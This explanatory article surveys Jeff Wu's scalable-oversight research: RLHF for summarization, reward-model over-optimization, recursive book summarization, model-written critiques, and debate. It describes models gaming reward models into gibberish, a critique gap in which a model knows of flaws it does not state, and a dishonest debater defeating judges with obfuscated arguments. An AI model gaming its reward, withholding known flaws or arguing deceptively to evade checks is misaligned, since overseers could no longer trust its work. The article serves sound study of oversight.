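# Jeff Wu on scalable oversight and AI-assisted evaluation

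## Human feedback and its first failures, 2019–2020

Jeff Wu, also credited as Jeffrey Wu, is a researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Wu co-wrote a series of papers between 2019 and 2023 on how to train an AI system on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge. Wu was one of several safety researchers who left the company in 2024, according to Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

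Wu's role differed across the five main papers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models on people's choices among their outputs. Wu was third author, after Ziegler and Stiennon, who shared equal credit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists its first four authors, including Wu, in random order. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) dealt with whole novels. Wu was first and corresponding author, with credit equal to Long Ouyang's. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had models write criticism of summaries. Wu was again corresponding author and one of three equal contributors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), whose first author is Collin Burns, lists Wu last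 of twelve authors.

Nearly all the evidence about Wu's thinking comes from joint work. Wu had between six and eleven co-authors on each paper, so the papers are good evidence of what Wu was willing to sign but weak evidence of which ideas were Wu's own.

### Training on human comparisons

People can often tell a good summary from a bad one without being able to write a formula for the difference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments to further train a language model, a system that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The basic procedure has three steps.

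1. The language model writes several outputs for the same input, and a labeler, meaning a person paid to write, compare or rate outputs, picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues showed four at a time, so that a labeler who had read a long article once could judge four summaries of it. They had earlier asked for scores from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as the model changed.
2. The researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes an input and an output and returns a single number, and training raises the number for outputs that labelers picked relative to the ones they passed over. In the two-way version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
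3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that it writes outputs with high scores. The reward model stands in for the labelers here, which keeps the cost down: Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training episodes on at most 60,000 human labels.

The reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and its scores mean little outside that range. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the algorithm maximizes this modified reward:

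R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here x is the input, such as a Reddit post, and y is the output, such as a summary of it. The reward model's score is r(x, y). The original model would write y in response to x with probability ρ(y|x), and π(y|x) is the corresponding probability for the model in training. The logarithm is natural. The researchers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the original.

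If training makes a summary ten times as likely as it was at the start, that summary loses about 0.07 points of reward, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3 and β was 0.03 for Reddit posts in 2019. This penalty is small, because Ziegler and colleagues scaled r so that scores for the original model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. The log ratio, averaged over everything the new model writes, equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.

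The ideal solution takes the original model's probability for each output, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A large β leaves the original model nearly unchanged. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to whichever output has the highest score, whether or not it is sensible. Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, and the model produced text such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

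A coding error during the same project flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model stayed fluent while it learned to produce the text that labelers would rate worst. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low. The researchers were asleep during the run, and by the end the model wrote only sexually explicit text.

### When people cannot judge the result

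RLHF assumes that labelers can tell which output is better. That is plausible for a summary of a short post, but much less so for a summary of an entire scientific subfield, an example from Wu and colleagues, because most labelers would lack the time and expertise. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and the term also covers methods for doing so. Wu and colleagues credit the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. Some current usage is more ambitious. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applies the term to aligning models that are smarter than people, whereas the older definition also covers weaker models whose output a labeler lacks the time to evaluate well.

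Three proposals that Wu's coauthors made in 2018 shaped Wu's papers. The task of writing a research report on what to do about climate change can illustrate all three.

Iterated amplification, by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, trains a model to imitate a person assisted by copies of the current model, then repeats the process with the improved model. The person might ask the copies narrower questions, such as how effective it is to reduce food waste, and assemble the report from their answers. The next model learns to write such a report directly, and copies of it then help the person with a harder task.

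Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which models argue against each other before a human judge. One model defends the report's ranking of climate measures and another attacks it, until the disagreement comes down to one figure in one source, which the judge can check even though they could not have checked the whole report.

Recursive reward modeling, proposed by Jan Leike and colleagues, uses models trained on easier tasks to help people evaluate harder ones. For example, people might first train one model to check citations and another to check arithmetic, since they can judge both tasks themselves. They would then use those models to help them compare whole reports, and their comparisons would train the reward model for report writing.

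All three rest on the premise that judging with help is easier than judging alone. Saunders and colleagues state more exactly that evaluating the help must be simpler than evaluating the task. They give the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to verify once someone has pointed it out than to find. If evaluating the help is not simpler, a person who could not judge the report cannot judge the assistant's help either.

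In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tried amplification only on simple algorithmic tasks. The assistance these proposals describe mostly has to happen in ordinary language. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as a safety reason for their own project, arguing that human feedback had to work on text before people and models could reason together about hard questions.

### The summarizer that copied

The 2019 experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI had released GPT-2, a language model, that year, and Wu was also second author of the GPT-2 paper. The method quickly worked for style. The model had to continue a passage of fiction either cheerfully or with vivid physical detail. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% of the time for physical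 detail.

Summarization went less smoothly. Ziegler and colleagues used Reddit posts, whose writers often add a summary labeled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), and CNN and Daily Mail news articles, which come with reference summaries. They trained one summarizer per dataset on 60,000 labels, then compared it with several alternatives on 1,024 articles from that dataset. Three labelers voted on each article.

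| The trained summarizer against | Wins on TL;DR | Wins on CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 96% | 91% |
| A model trained to imitate the reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues' small summarization model beat human writers 96% of the time, a result they called worrisome. The model lost to a rule that copies the first three sentences, and it mostly copied too, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. Its copying was selective. Across all Reddit posts, 28% of its summaries began with the post's first three words, but almost none did when the post began with "hi" or something similar. This selectivity may not have come from the labels, because the original model also skipped such openings.

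Ziegler and colleagues offered two readings. On the first, copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The labelers had instructions to penalize false statements and repetition, but none about copying. When the original model happened to copy a sentence, the sentence was true, so training reinforced copying. The researchers themselves checked 30 summaries per dataset from the model trained on human feedback and found 26 accurate on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/Daily Mail. For the model trained to imitate reference summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. That model paraphrased more, and it often introduced errors by swapping names or running sentences together.

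That reading does not explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. The second reading is that the labelers were checking mainly for copying, which is quick and lets a labeler get through a lot of work. Labels also arrived continuously while the model trained, so the reward model had often been trained on bad labels before anyone noticed them. The agreement rates are at least consistent with a shared shortcut. When choosing the best of four TL;DR summaries, where chance agreement is 25%, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler 38%. Given their margins of error, the last two figures are too close for me to rely on the difference.

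Later evidence suggests that the 2019 labelers judged news summaries better than Reddit summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own, more carefully trained labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a CNN/Daily Mail article to its reference summary. The researchers reread a sample of 143 such judgments and found them reasonable. In the 20 cases where the labelers had most strongly favored the copied sentences, 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point, often one that a reader would have known from the headline, and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The 2019 labelers may therefore have been right to prefer copied sentences on news, because the reference summaries were poor. On Reddit, they had preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary 97% of the time, while the 2020 labelers gave simple copying low marks. The 2020 project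 filtered its posts more strictly, which may account for part of the change, but bad judging in 2019 is the more likely explanation.

Ziegler and colleagues also doubted that picking the best of four summaries was the right task for labelers. When all four are flawed, a labeler must weigh an omission in one against an error in another, and honest people weigh these differently. The team suggested asking labelers to describe a summary's problems in words or to correct the summary. Two people who disagree about which problem is worse may still agree that both problems are real. Saunders and colleagues later trained models to write such descriptions.

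### Closer work with labelers

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the labeling problems. They collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, which left time to check quality. They paid labelers by the hour, trained them on examples with immediate feedback, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the post. This exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had already read it.

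On a set of two-way comparisons, where chance agreement is 50%, labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The 2019 figures are not directly comparable because they came from four-way comparisons.

The project gathered about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used larger models in the style of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model, also trained on feedback, did better still. It had learned to write close to the length limit, which labelers liked, but after a correction for length they still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time. On a seven-point scale,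 45% of its summaries received the top score, compared with 23% of the human ones.

Wholesale copying also went away. The larger feedback model shared slightly less of its wording with the source posts than the equivalent imitation model did. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the better labels, because the 2020 models learned to imitate human summaries before reinforcement learning began. When Ziegler and colleagues tried that order in 2019, whole-sentence copying had already fallen to 6% on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/Daily Mail. The comparison with imitation is also incomplete. The labels took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have labelers spend the same effort writing high-quality summaries for another model to imitate. Their result shows that feedback beats imitating the casual summaries Reddit users write for their own posts, but a model trained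 on careful summaries might have been harder to beat.

### Over-optimization

A reward model can be unreliable even when its labelers are reliable. To test theirs, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers against an earlier version of it, using different values of β, and asked labelers to compare the results with the human summaries. The summaries improved under light optimization, but under heavier optimization the labelers' preference fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the two were anti-correlated, so that a higher score went with a worse summary. This is called over-optimization, which means pushing a reward model's score so high that the quality it is meant to measure gets worse.

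Three summarizers trained against that reward model, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 from their starting point. The project's final models, trained against later reward models, had divergences of 18 and 14. The published examples of over-optimized text come from a model at 250. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a colleague who watched Netflix at work and about old scars used many of the same odd phrases, though each summary kept the rough gist of its post.

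This happened even though the reward models were accurate by ordinary standards. On news summaries, which it had never trained on, the final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). But average accuracy is a poor guide here, because optimization selects the outputs with the highest scores, including those whose scores are too high. Stiennon and colleagues found several such errors by hand. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The smaller model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even for posts whose writers were telling an embarrassing story and wanted no advice.

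Going back to a fixed formula would not have helped. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, counts how much wording a summary shares with a reference. Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest, using ROUGE in one test and their reward models in another. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE.

The copying of 2019 and the gibberish of 2020 call for different remedies. If labelers judge badly, even a perfect reward model will reproduce their errors, and more labels of the same kind will not correct them. Having the same labelers evaluate the finished model will not expose the problem either, a danger that Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged in their own evaluations. The problem came to light only when researchers read the summaries themselves. A reward model that mispredicts what labelers prefer is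 easier to catch, because researchers can check its predictions with the labelers. Fresh comparisons, a larger reward model or a higher β can help correct it.

That second check depends on how well people can judge the output. Stiennon and colleagues worked with Reddit posts of a few hundred words, which the researchers could read themselves, and they could train labelers until the two groups agreed. On a task too long or too specialized for either group, over-optimization could go unnoticed, and training would not give labelers the missing expertise. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in such tasks, and proposed training models to help people evaluate them quickly and accurately. Wu and colleagues tried this the following year on entire books.

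## Summarizing books by recursive decomposition, 2021

Almost anyone can judge a summary of a novel, but only after reading the novel. Wu and colleagues found that labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour or more to summarize it. One whole-book summary therefore cost over 50 times as much as one label on a small part of the task. In the time labelers spent on about 100,000 small labels, they could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books. Books are still short enough that researchers can pay people to read a few dozen in full and check whether the cheaper supervision worked.

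### Splitting the book

Task decomposition means splitting a task into simpler subtasks whose answers help a person do or judge the whole task. Wu and colleagues used a fixed program to split each book into passages of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), preferably at chapter boundaries or blank lines. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 summarized each passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, the model summarized each group, and the process repeated until one summary covered the whole book.

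The table works through an invented 100,000-word book, with tenfold compression at every level.

| Level | Number of tasks | Input to each task | Output of each task | Total words left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 200 | 500 words of the book | 50 words | 10,000 |
| Groups of ten summaries | 20 | 500 words of summaries | 50 words | 1,000 |
| Whole book | 1 | 1,000 words of summaries | 100 words | 100 |

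A labeler who compares two versions of the final summary reads 1,000 words of input instead of 100,000. The real trees also had about 200 passages and 20 groups, but compression was weaker near the top, so they usually had one more level and a longer final summary.

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the program puts earlier summaries from the same level in front of it, as many as fit within the model's 2,048-token limit. Every task then has the same form, and one model can do them all. Separate models for the two lowest levels had worked less well.

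Training mostly followed the 2020 recipe of imitation, comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning. Each summary got its own reward, and no reward passed up or down the tree. Labelers judged a summary only against the text the model had received. If a lower summary named the wrong murderer, a higher summary that repeated the name counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to use the lower summaries as an aid and check the book when something looked wrong. They did not do this because their models could take in so little text, and because it would have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

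That choice affects how the project relates to the 2018 proposals. Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition, trained from the leaves (the passages) upward rather than on the entire tree from the start. They left out amplification's further step of training one model to do the whole task directly, which would have required a model that could read a whole book at once. They also describe the method as a form of recursive reward modeling, if the lower summaries count as help for the person evaluating the higher ones. In practice the fit is loose, because the labelers graded the higher summaries against the lower ones, rather than using the lower ones to help grade them against the book.

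Wu, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike called the project "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques" in OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021).

### Results on 40 new books

Famous books make a poor test because a model's training data may already cover them. Without seeing any text or summary, GPT-3 answered questions about the books in one standard dataset better than earlier systems did on most measures. Wu and colleagues therefore used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, all published too late to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better.

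Over 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries scored 6, about the average for a human-written summary, and over 15% scored 5. The model's average was well below the human one, but it did clearly better than a model of the same size trained only to imitate labelers' summaries. Nonfiction was easier for the models, and all six nonfiction books were among the eleven whose model summaries had the highest average ratings.

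Training on the first subtree, meaning the opening 10 to 13 passages and the one summary that combines them, worked about as well as training on the full tree. This suggests that longer books need not require more human feedback. The result is less encouraging for oversight, because feedback near the top of the tree, where labelers depend most on model-written input, brought no measurable gain.

The last full-tree model was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues offered several possible reasons for the trouble with full-tree training. Labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so feedback was noisier higher up the tree. Passages also made up only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks, although they are most of the tree. But the researchers had no good explanation for why more data made the model worse, and they could not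 rule out a bug.

The project also tested whether training on comparisons worked better than training on carefully written examples alone, an experiment Stiennon and colleagues could not afford. On opening passages, labelers took about 6.5 minutes to write a summary but only about 1.8 minutes per comparison, partly because they compared three summaries after one reading. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. At those speeds, the better model required about 1,400 hours of labeling and the other about 2,200. With half as much data, the two methods performed about equally, so comparisons improved the model more than additional written summaries only after it had learned from a good number of examples.

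### Where splitting fails

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors compound as the model summarizes its own summaries. The labelers' most common complaint was that the model confused characters. *In an Instant* is a novel about a girl who dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one of the model's summaries, which scored 2, her friend Mo dies in the crash instead but later appears at a wedding. Many summaries also read as lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

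Splitting books into passages caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up slowly. If a novel shows growing resentment through dozens of small details, each may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme can be lost from the final summary.

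Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to separate these failures. They measure the share of an ideal score that a split-up system keeps, and write it as a product of three shares:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model)

ρ(task) is the share of the ideal score that the best possible combiner could reach if every piece came with the best possible notes within a fixed length and format. ρ(aggregator) measures how much of that score the actual combiner would keep with the same perfect notes, and ρ(model) accounts for the errors in the real notes. If the shares were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the system would keep about 65% of the ideal score, and even perfect models could not raise it above 80%. A better model would usually avoid confusing two characters. The lost theme mostly lowers ρ(task).

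However, ρ(task) depends on what the system has each piece return. Xu and colleagues give the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If each piece returns only its own second-smallest number, the combiner may miss the answer, but if each returns its two smallest, the combiner can always find it. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they added a question about the book to every step of the tree. By their own count, the final output then clearly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. This required running the whole tree again for each question and knowing what to ask. A reader who has not noticed the resentment in a novel will not think to ask about it.

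The research organization Ought studied factored cognition, the more general problem of when a group can do complex intellectual work if each person sees only a small part of it. Owain Evans (2020) reported one of its experiments in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Ought built short arguments for claims about movie reviews and showed each participant a single step without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some bad arguments by spotting implausible steps, but they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid. Ought judged the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

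This is fairly weak evidence against decomposition. Ought expected better participant guidelines, more kinds of evidence and larger trees to improve the results, so the disagreement may partly reflect how it ran the experiment. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, thought the results were inconclusive and could not find a later update. Some work can clearly be split up: a commenter on *Solving math problems by relay*, a related experiment, recalled a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast primality test, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Still, Ought's result suggests that judging a fragment out of context can be hard even when the whole argument is short.

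### Writing and checking summaries now

Wu's team had to split books because GPT-3 could not process a whole book at once. Newer models can do this for ordinary novels. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarize 150 novels, averaging about 147,000 tokens, each in a single pass. They matched every sentence of these summaries, and of the novels' Wikipedia plot summaries, to the chapters it described. GPT 5.4's summaries skipped 17% of chapters, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 24%, and Wikipedia's 22%. The model figures include runs in which the model received only the title and author. Across all nine models, supplying the text cut the share of skipped chapters from 42% to 27%, so the models were not just relying on memory.

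GPT 5.4's summaries were somewhat longer than Wikipedia's, which makes it easier to cover more chapters. Most models also gave too much space to endings, whereas the 2021 model favored earlier material. Hicke and colleagues graded coverage but not accuracy. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) did grade accuracy and found frequent false statements in book-length summarization, but it tested older models such as GPT-4o.

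Decomposition is therefore no longer necessary to produce a plausible summary of a novel, though it may still produce a better one. Xu and colleagues show that splitting the text must work better beyond some length if the quality lost in a single pass grows faster than in proportion to length, while the loss per piece stays bounded. That length depends on the model, and they tested models of GPT-4o's generation. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write code to examine a long text, choose how to divide it, and call itself on the parts. On four long-context tasks, this did much better than giving the model the text directly, even when the text would have fit in its context window. This is good evidence that a model can learn to decompose real tasks instead of following a fixed program, a question Wu's team had raised.

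*LongNovel* (2026) tested how well models check summaries by giving them a long stretch of fiction and a summary, then asking whether the summary contained errors. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash had a balanced accuracy of 83% and GPT-5.2 had 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing scores 50%. The test had only 100 summaries at that length, so the gap between the models could be due to chance.

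Splitting the check into pieces did not reliably help. In one version, a program paired each piece of the summary with the most relevant part of the text, and the summary failed if any piece failed. GPT-5.2 went from 74% to 75%, while the older DeepSeek-v3 fell from 67% to 50%. This is probably because small error rates add up. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound pieces, and its mistakes are independent, a sound summary of 20 pieces passes only 36% of the time (0.95^20).

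A check that follows the summary tree has done better. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, summarized 22 books much as Wu's team had and kept all the intermediate summaries. For each claim in the final summary, their system looks for supporting sentences one level down, then repeats the search for those sentences, continuing toward the book's text. If a claim has support at one level but not further down, the system can estimate where the error entered. Depending on its settings, it caught 71% or 87% of unsupported claims. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 31% when it received the whole book, and GPT-4.1 Mini caught 18%. Both models are weak by current standards, so the gap is probably smaller now.

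A strong model can thus check a summary against a whole novel with fair accuracy, without splitting the novel into parts. A person still needs 12 hours to read the book. To check the summary or the model's verdict faster, the person needs a link from each claim to a short passage. Hicke and colleagues did split the novel when they matched summaries to chapters, giving the matching model one chapter at a time because they did not trust models to do the matching with the full text.

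Tracing claims back to the text also cannot show what a summary leaves out. A summary of *A Promised Land* could have a supporting passage for every sentence and still omit that Obama became president.

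## Model-written critiques as help for human evaluators, 2022

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques, which describe a flaw in an answer in natural language, and tested whether the critiques helped labelers. The premise was that a reader may miss a flaw, such as a summary of Obama's memoir leaving out the presidency, but can easily check for it once someone points it out. Labelers would still describe problems in words, as Ziegler and colleagues had suggested, but a model would write the first draft of those descriptions.

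The project used short texts. Labelers wrote questions about stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles, such as "Summarize the story's setting," and each answer was a summary of up to a paragraph. One model learned five tasks from labelers' examples:

- **Answer:** write the summary.
- **Judge:** decide whether an answer has any flaw.
- **Critique:** state a flaw. For a story set inside the game Minecraft, one critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.
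- **Rate the critique:** decide whether a critique is valid and helpful.
- **Refine:** write a better answer, with or without a critique to work from.

The researchers trained the same model to write both answers and critiques, so they expected any knowledge of a mistake available to it when answering to be available when critiquing too. With separate models, a missed flaw might only have meant that the critic was the weaker model.

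### What the critiques did for labelers

The main experiment used passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, longer than those in training, so that the critiques would make more difference. The answers came from the best model, a labeler doing the task honestly, and the same labeler planting a flaw that was hard to spot. Half of the labelers worked without critiques. The others saw eight model critiques per answer, minus duplicates, and could adopt any of them with a click.

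Labelers with help found about 50% more critiques and took little extra time. On model-written answers, help raised the share that labelers criticized from 54% to 78% and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional critiques were minor, and most concerned omissions, but labelers also found more of the serious flaws.

Labelers edited only 15% of the model critiques they adopted, so a higher count could mean that they accepted whatever the model suggested. This could be checked because the person who wrote each misleading answer had also written down its planted flaw. Labelers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. These writers also judged whether each critique was valid, and they accepted 71% of the assisted critiques and 73% of the unassisted ones. This is fairly good evidence that labelers were not accepting suggestions blindly, although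 even with help they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The experiment did not show that critiques produce better training data. RLHF mostly uses comparisons between answers, and Saunders and colleagues had first tried using critiques to help labelers make them, measuring accuracy against the combined judgment of five unaided people. Human-written critiques improved accuracy, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise. The team dropped the setup because it required so much labeling.

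### The critique gap

A model might be able to detect a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having the model write several answers to a question and selecting one in different ways. Selection by judgment takes the answer the model rates least likely to be flawed. In selection by critique, the model critiques each answer, a person rates each critique's validity and severity, and the answer with the mildest critique is selected.

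Suppose a model writes two answers per question, and half of all its answers are good. Both are good in 25% of pairs and both are bad in another 25%, so choosing between them matters only in the remaining 50%. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| How the answer is selected | Correct choices in mixed pairs | Good answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50% |
| By critique | 70% | 60% |
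| By the model's judgment | 90% | 70% |
| Perfectly | 100% | 75% |

The critique gap is the difference between selection by judgment and selection by critique, here 10 percentage points. On summarization, the real gap was positive and about the same across the five models, even though the stronger ones were better at critiquing their own answers. Showing people eight critiques per answer instead of one helped, but still seemed less effective than the model's own judgment.

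On the synthetic tasks, which a program could grade, the gap was positive for finding values that satisfy a logical formula but negative for addition and for a set of reading questions. A negative gap is possible because, in selection by critique, the model can guess at a flaw and the person or program rejects bad guesses. The gap may have narrowed with scale on most synthetic tasks, but it widened on the reading questions.

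The gap matters if developers train on critiques. If an answer earns a high reward whenever the critic states no convincing flaw, training would produce more answers with flaws that the model can detect but does not state, which would be another form of over-optimization. Closing the gap would let people notice such answers. In a discussion they labeled "highly speculative," Saunders and colleagues thought this could be a substantial step toward solving technical alignment.

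Some of the measured gap may not come from unstated flaws, however. The model might rate an answer as poor because its writing style resembles a careless labeler's, without having a particular flaw to report. Critiques may also have an advantage on harder tasks. If nobody knows about a certain type of security hole, human labels cannot teach a model to judge code as unsafe because of it, but a critic might still point out the hole to someone who can confirm it.

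### From demonstration to debate

Saunders and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect critiques to extend what people can supervise. They borrowed an analogy from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's work on debate, in which the person is a computer with limited time and the model has unlimited computing power. Complexity theory groups problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them, and in this analogy each training method can solve a different class.

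| Training method | What the person must do | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | Solve the problem | P: quick to solve |
| Human evaluation, as in RLHF | Check a proposed answer | NP: a correct answer is quick to check |
| Two-step recursive reward modeling | Check a critique of the answer | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Debate without a fixed number of steps | Judge the end of a chain of objections and replies | PSPACE: solvable with limited memory, however long it takes |

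Sudoku illustrates the second row, since checking a completed grid is much easier than solving the puzzle. The third row covers questions of the form "Is there an answer to which no valid objection exists?" The person only has to recognize a valid objection, not find it. A model that critiques critiques would add another level to the hierarchy, and each further round of critique would add one more.

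This describes what perfect players could achieve. In the paper's appendix, the researchers tested whether real models could manage even two-step debate. In this form of debate, one model answers, another critiques, and the answer counts as good only if the critique fails. The researchers took pairs of honest and misleading answers and had their largest model write several critiques of each. For each answer, they kept the critique that the model rated most helpful, and they used those ratings to guess which answer was misleading. More critiques improved the guesses, but accuracy seemed to level off below what the model achieved by judging the answers directly. On this task, two-step debate would probably give a worse training signal than ordinary human feedback.

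Saunders and colleagues had several reasons not to give up on debate. The model's ratings may have favored nitpicks over serious objections, so a model trained to rate severity might do better. Their task was also easy enough that labelers may have erred mostly through occasional carelessness, and such errors average out with enough data. Debate should help more where people make the same mistake consistently. These explanations are reasonable, but the project did not test them.

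### When checking is not easier

Labelers agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was better, no more often than they agreed about answers, which casts some doubt on the paper's premise. People can agree that two critiques are valid and still rank them differently, but without an independent standard of quality, a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a bad one. Labelers also needed at most about ten minutes per answer, so critiques had little room to help, and the results may not carry over to harder tasks.

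Some problems may not split into easier ones. For example, an answer about how to solve climate change may depend on hard economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the climate. Some flaws may also be impossible to put into words, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that this might be a core difficulty of alignment.

Barnes and Christiano had described a further difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, in *Debate update* in 2020. They ran debates between people, many of them about physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained an error nobody could locate. They thanked Wu, among others, for helpful conversations.

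Their simplest example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but no known practical method can factor it. The dishonest debater insists that it is prime and splits the claim into two parts, that it has no factors below some value X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that one part must be false but cannot tell which without factoring the number. Splitting the claim further does not help. The dishonest debater can likewise say that a long, correct argument must contain an error they cannot locate. A judge who can check only a few steps will usually find nothing wrong in either case.

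This is an extreme form of the critique gap, and training the critic to write better critiques would not close it, because the critic cannot find the flaw either. The problem also weakens the theoretical case for debate, since the PSPACE result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

In a 2023 online discussion, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, did not see why the problem of obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He had never expected debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling to work at every level of capability, and he did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle to supervising AI-written alignment research for a while. Christiano partly agreed. He saw little sign of a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems, but thought obfuscated arguments were a large part of what stops these methods from scaling indefinitely.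 They therefore disagreed mainly about how capable a system the methods need to work for.

Leike, John Schulman and Wu had already set out the more limited goal in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, published in August 2022, two months after the critique paper. Their plan had three parts: training models with human feedback, training models to help people evaluate, and training models to do alignment research. Their main approach to the second part was based on recursive reward modeling, and their examples included the book summaries, the critiques and a model that looked up evidence on the web. They thought a solution that scaled indefinitely would be very hard to find, so they aimed instead for a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, who would increasingly review its work.

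The plan therefore relies on the same premise as the critique paper. Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it," especially with AI assistance, but offered no test of this. They warned that assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistant, and that the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous.

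### A debate without finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side does not have to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks the estimate as too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one a person can judge. The prover earns points by exposing errors in the estimates.

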